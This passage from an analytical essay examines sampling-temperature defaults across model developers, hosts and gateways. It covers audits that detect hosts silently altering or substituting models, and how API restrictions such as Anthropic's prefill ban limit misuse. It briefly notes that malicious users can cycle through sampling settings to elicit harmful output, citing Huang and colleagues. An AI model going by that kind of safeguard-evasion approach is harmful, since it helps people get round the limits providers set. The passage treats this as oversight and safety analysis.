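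The first two rows come from Qwen's model card. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reproduces DeepSeek's advice, and Unsloth's *Kimi K3* is a third-party guide. The gpt-oss value comes from a copy of OpenAI's *gpt-oss* repository. The Llama values are in a file that Meta published with the weights, as Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* explains. A presence penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and Qwen suggests using one to stop endless repetition.

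The newer models mostly use a temperature of 1. Anthropic probably fixed the same value for its newest models, so a user who follows the model card gets about the same temperature as a Claude customer, who can't change it. Qwen gives performance as its reason, so Anthropic may also have chosen 1 for quality, although that wouldn't explain why it banned other values. For agents, the advice is to lower top-p on DeepSeek's model but raise it on Kimi K3.

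Qwen used to recommend a lower temperature for reasoning. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, a copy of an older model card, recommends 0.6 and warns against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. In the earlier example, the model has a 1 percent chance of harm on ordinary prompts and a 60 percent chance on risky ones. Moving from 0.6 to 1 in that example raises the harmful-output rate from 0.71 to 1.59 percent and lowers the correlation between copies from 0.62 to 0.22. The real effect could be smaller if the newer models' training has sharpened their probabilities.

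### What people get if they don't choose

If a request doesn't set the temperature, the serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests, has to choose one. Modular's serving program uses the customer's value if there is one, then the developer's, then its own default. vLLM, another serving program, also applies the developer's values by default, reading them from a file stored with the weights. It didn't always do this. In an older vLLM example, *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, the user has to ask for the file.

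Hosting companies choose their own settings. Together AI uses the values in the developer's file, while Replicate's *openai/gpt-oss-20b* lists a default temperature of 0.1, a tenth of the value in the sample code. On LM Studio, *openai-gpt-oss-20b-preset*, which one user published for a MacBook, sets the temperature to 0.7. The next table applies these three temperatures to the same invented example, leaving out the preset's other settings.

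| Source of the temperature | Temperature | Harm on ordinary prompts | Harm on risky prompts | Overall rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample code | 1 | 1% | 60% | 1.59% | 0.22 |
| One user's preset | 0.7 | 0.14% | 64% | 0.78% | 0.52 |
| Replicate's default | 0.1 | Negligible | 98% | 0.98% | 0.98 |

A business that never thought about temperature could end up in any of these rows. It's unclear how common each one is, because systematic data on what people run is hard to find.

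A default can cancel the effect of a setting the user chose. In a vLLM discussion from March 2025, a developer traced a user's problem to the default settings file published with Qwen2.5-VL, an older model that reads images. The file set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. After vLLM's server began to apply such files, raising the temperature on that model did almost nothing, because it could choose from only one token. Copies of the model given identical prompts would have failed together, even though their owner had asked for randomness.

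In ordinary deployments, the default setting may matter more than whether users are allowed to change it. A malicious user can ignore both and try other settings until one works, as Huang and colleagues did in 2023.

### Audits of hosting companies

Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a host, and the host may not run the model as published. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for this that needs only text. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from a trusted copy of the weights. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test then calculates

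distance = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The auditor repeats the calculation on two groups of trusted answers to find out how large the distance can get by chance. In trials with known alterations, such as weights stored at lower precision (quantization), the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent with about ten answers to each prompt.

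In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, covering four Llama models at nine companies. They requested a temperature of 1 and compared the answers with those from two trusted versions, one at full precision and one at the common 16-bit precision. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 (35 percent) did.

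Every Perplexity endpoint failed. In one example, three completions from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B all gave a book the same publisher and year, while those from the trusted copy varied. Gao and colleagues thought Perplexity was serving a less varied distribution. A lower temperature or a tighter top-p could produce that pattern, but they didn't establish the cause. The distance between Perplexity's outputs and the trusted copy's was about as large as the distance between Llama 3 8B's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

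Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no host learned of the results before publication.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared hosts by asking models trivial questions, such as to name a random number between 1 and 100. Models have strong and distinctive preferences (Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time). The study compared 34 pairs of hosts across 31 models, with both hosts in each pair offering the same model. In ten pairs (29 percent), the hosts' answers differed at least as much as those of the most similar 5 percent of pairs of different models. The typical pair was much closer. Bruckner warns that updated weights or openly reduced precision could explain the gaps, so they aren't evidence of fraud.

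Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, give the most direct evidence about temperature. They studied 37 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B on OpenRouter. On 36 of them, they sent 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and checked whether the first 16 tokens changed as they should. Six endpoints, five of them serving Gemma, appeared to ignore the temperature. The true number may be lower, because a test with 20 prompts can misclassify an endpoint, particularly when the model's opening words are nearly certain. Eight endpoints used 4-bit weights, including five of the six that appeared to ignore the temperature, and two were documented as adding their own system prompt.

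Mei and colleagues designed their test to catch hosts that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, so it treats different temperatures, penalties and system prompts as legitimate. The test rarely flagged the 26 endpoints without any of the departures above. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' 35 percent from 2024, because they counted any detectable difference from the weights.

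The test had to allow for these differences. The developer's own endpoint for the Qwen model appears to apply a presence penalty of about 1.5, as the model card recommends for direct answers. When Mei and colleagues left penalties out of their calibration, the test wrongly flagged that endpoint in 27 percent of audits with short answers.

Other auditors leave temperature out on purpose. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that a gateway paid by the token makes no extra profit by changing it. Hosts therefore have less reason to cheat on temperature than on the model itself. But a host can still set the temperature wrong by mistake or forget to change a default, and an audit aimed at fraud can miss these errors.

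### Why different hosts may still fail together

Most of this variety doesn't affect the prompts that matter, so it offers little protection against mass failure. If equal numbers of customers used each of the three temperatures in the gpt-oss table, the correlation between two randomly chosen copies would be 0.49, compared with 0.22 if everyone used a temperature of 1. On a risky prompt, most copies fail at all three settings.

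Hosts also differ in precision, system prompts and software. These differences might affect outputs more than temperature does, because they can change which answer is most likely. According to Mei and colleagues, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) shows that the serving program can change a model's outputs even when the weights and settings stay the same.

Bruckner's data gives a rough idea of how much answers vary between hosts. At a temperature of zero, 90.4 percent of his questions got the same answer every time from a given host, and 84.5 percent did when he pooled the hosts, a difference of only about six percentage points. However, he asked each question just three times at that temperature, and the one-word answers left little room for variation.

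Hosts that produce different text don't necessarily fail in different ways either. Gao and colleagues compared how much hosts' text differed with how much their scores on programming problems differed, and found only a moderate relationship. These audits don't report the figure needed here, which is how often two hosts of the same model both give harmful answers to the same prompt. A risky prompt that exploits something the model learned in training will probably work at most hosts, since they all start from the same weights.

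### Closed models sold through other companies

Customers can also buy closed models through clouds and gateways, which must handle requests that use settings the model no longer accepts. Anthropic's own API rejects such requests, while OpenRouter ignores the sampling settings on Opus 4.7 and ProAndMax's library imitates a forbidden prefill.

Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, instead converts the temperature that a user requests. Its Anthropic-compatible API multiplies the number by 0.6 to suit existing applications, according to a copy of the Kimi K2 model card at FriendliAI. A program written for Claude that asks for a temperature of 1 runs Kimi at 0.6. In the invented example, this lowers the chance of harm on an ordinary prompt from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, but raises it on a risky prompt from 60 to 66 percent. Moonshot documents the conversion, but a developer comparing the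 two models "at the same temperature" could easily miss it.

A setting that a service ignores can also start working later. OpenRouter ignored one way of setting the reasoning effort on newer Claude models until 22 June 2026, when it began applying it. Programs that had been sending the value for months could have changed behaviour that day with no change to their code. An evaluator who had tested such a program in May would have had to test it again.

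Customers can rarely see any of this. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) note that users can't see which settings a gateway applies or which model it calls. They tested ten commercial gateways and found silent substitutions of one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. Using Gao and colleagues' test, it found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's. Official providers of the same model can also differ. In Bruckner's data, GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were further apart than most pairs of hosts, perhaps for harmless reasons.

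A reseller can't restore a temperature control that Anthropic has removed, because it has no access to the model's probabilities. At most, it could imitate a lower temperature by taking a majority vote over several answers. A gateway that claims to sell Opus 4.7 is probably selling a different model if its answers become much more varied as the customer raises the temperature.

### After someone finds a harmful behaviour

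Suppose a tester finds that 1 percent of a model's sampled answers to ordinary prompts are harmful. The provider of a closed model can lower the temperature to 0.5 for everyone the same day, and customers can't undo the change. In the invented example, this cuts the overall rate of harmful answers by more than half.

When a provider sets the temperature for every customer, its mistakes reach all of them at once, just as its fixes do. If it doesn't know that some prompts are riskier at a new value, switching to that value makes harm on those prompts more likely for everyone. The provider can limit the damage by trying the new value on a small share of traffic first, and it can reverse the change as fast as it made it. Customers who can't choose the temperature have to wait for the provider to notice the problem.

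The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people already have. It can publish new weights or new advice, and users decide whether to adopt them. But some advice takes effect automatically, because programs such as vLLM read the developer's settings file. The developer could edit that file to change the temperature for everyone who downloads it again and doesn't set their own. The Qwen2.5-VL problem spread through this kind of file, so a developer's mistake can affect many users of an open model too, at least those running the same software.

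Developers can also check the hosts. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool for testing other companies' deployments of the Kimi models. Such a tool can expose a host that runs the model badly, but it doesn't enable the developer to correct the problem.

None of these measures affects a malicious user, who can keep using the old weights and settings indefinitely. When the provider of a closed model removes a setting, adds a classifier or retires the model, attackers lose access to the earlier version unless someone has stolen the weights.

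### How long a restriction can hold back a capability

An API restriction matters little to an attacker once an open-weight model can do the same work. Anthropic's ban on prefilling offers a way to estimate how long that takes. The first model it covered, Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February 2026. According to Qwen's list of releases, Qwen3.8-27B came out on 14 August, a little over six months later.

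Qwen's card compares Qwen3.8-27B with Opus 4.6 on nine text benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B scores higher on five, including competitive programming (90.3 to 88.8) and following instructions (79.5 to 62.5). Opus 4.6 scores higher on the other four, with its largest lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions (40.0 to 30.8). By this measure, the ban kept users from using prefilling with a model of roughly this ability for about half a year, and for longer on the hardest questions.

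The true gap could well be longer. Qwen ran the comparison itself, and two of its five wins are on benchmarks it built in-house. A third, on software engineering, isn't a like-for-like comparison, because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6. The benchmarks also don't measure dangerous skills, where a small open model might lag further behind. However, Qwen released a far larger open-weight model two days earlier, so the 27-billion-parameter version doesn't show the best that open-weight models could do.

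If a new model could find security holes that earlier ones missed, for example, defenders could use the half-year to repair them. The time helps much less against a harm that nobody can prepare for, such as advice on fraud. The estimate depends on open-weight developers continuing to publish their best models.

### What open access makes possible

The audits above give a reason to publish weights. Mei and colleagues' method requires the model's probability for every token. When a host swapped out 10 percent of responses, the method detected it in 69 percent of audits on longer Qwen answers, but in only 8 percent when limited to the top 20 tokens, the most OpenAI's API returns. The method also estimates the temperature used to generate a batch of text, and its estimates averaged 0.498 when the real value was 0.5. Customers of a closed model can't check its hidden temperature this way, because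 they don't have the weights to compare the text with.

Users also gain protections that a provider might not offer. A company can choose near-greedy decoding if a single failure would be disastrous, or add Howard and colleagues' software to preserve refusals if it needs high temperatures. Researchers can estimate rare failures with the methods that need a model's internal activity. An attacker can remove any of these protections from their own copy, but this doesn't affect the company's copy.

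People who run their own copy of a model can also keep using it unchanged. A hospital that has tested one version at one temperature can use that version for years, while a customer of a closed model has to repeat the tests whenever the provider retires the model or changes a default. The model's flaws also remain in the hospital's copy, and someone there has to notice when the developer publishes a correction.
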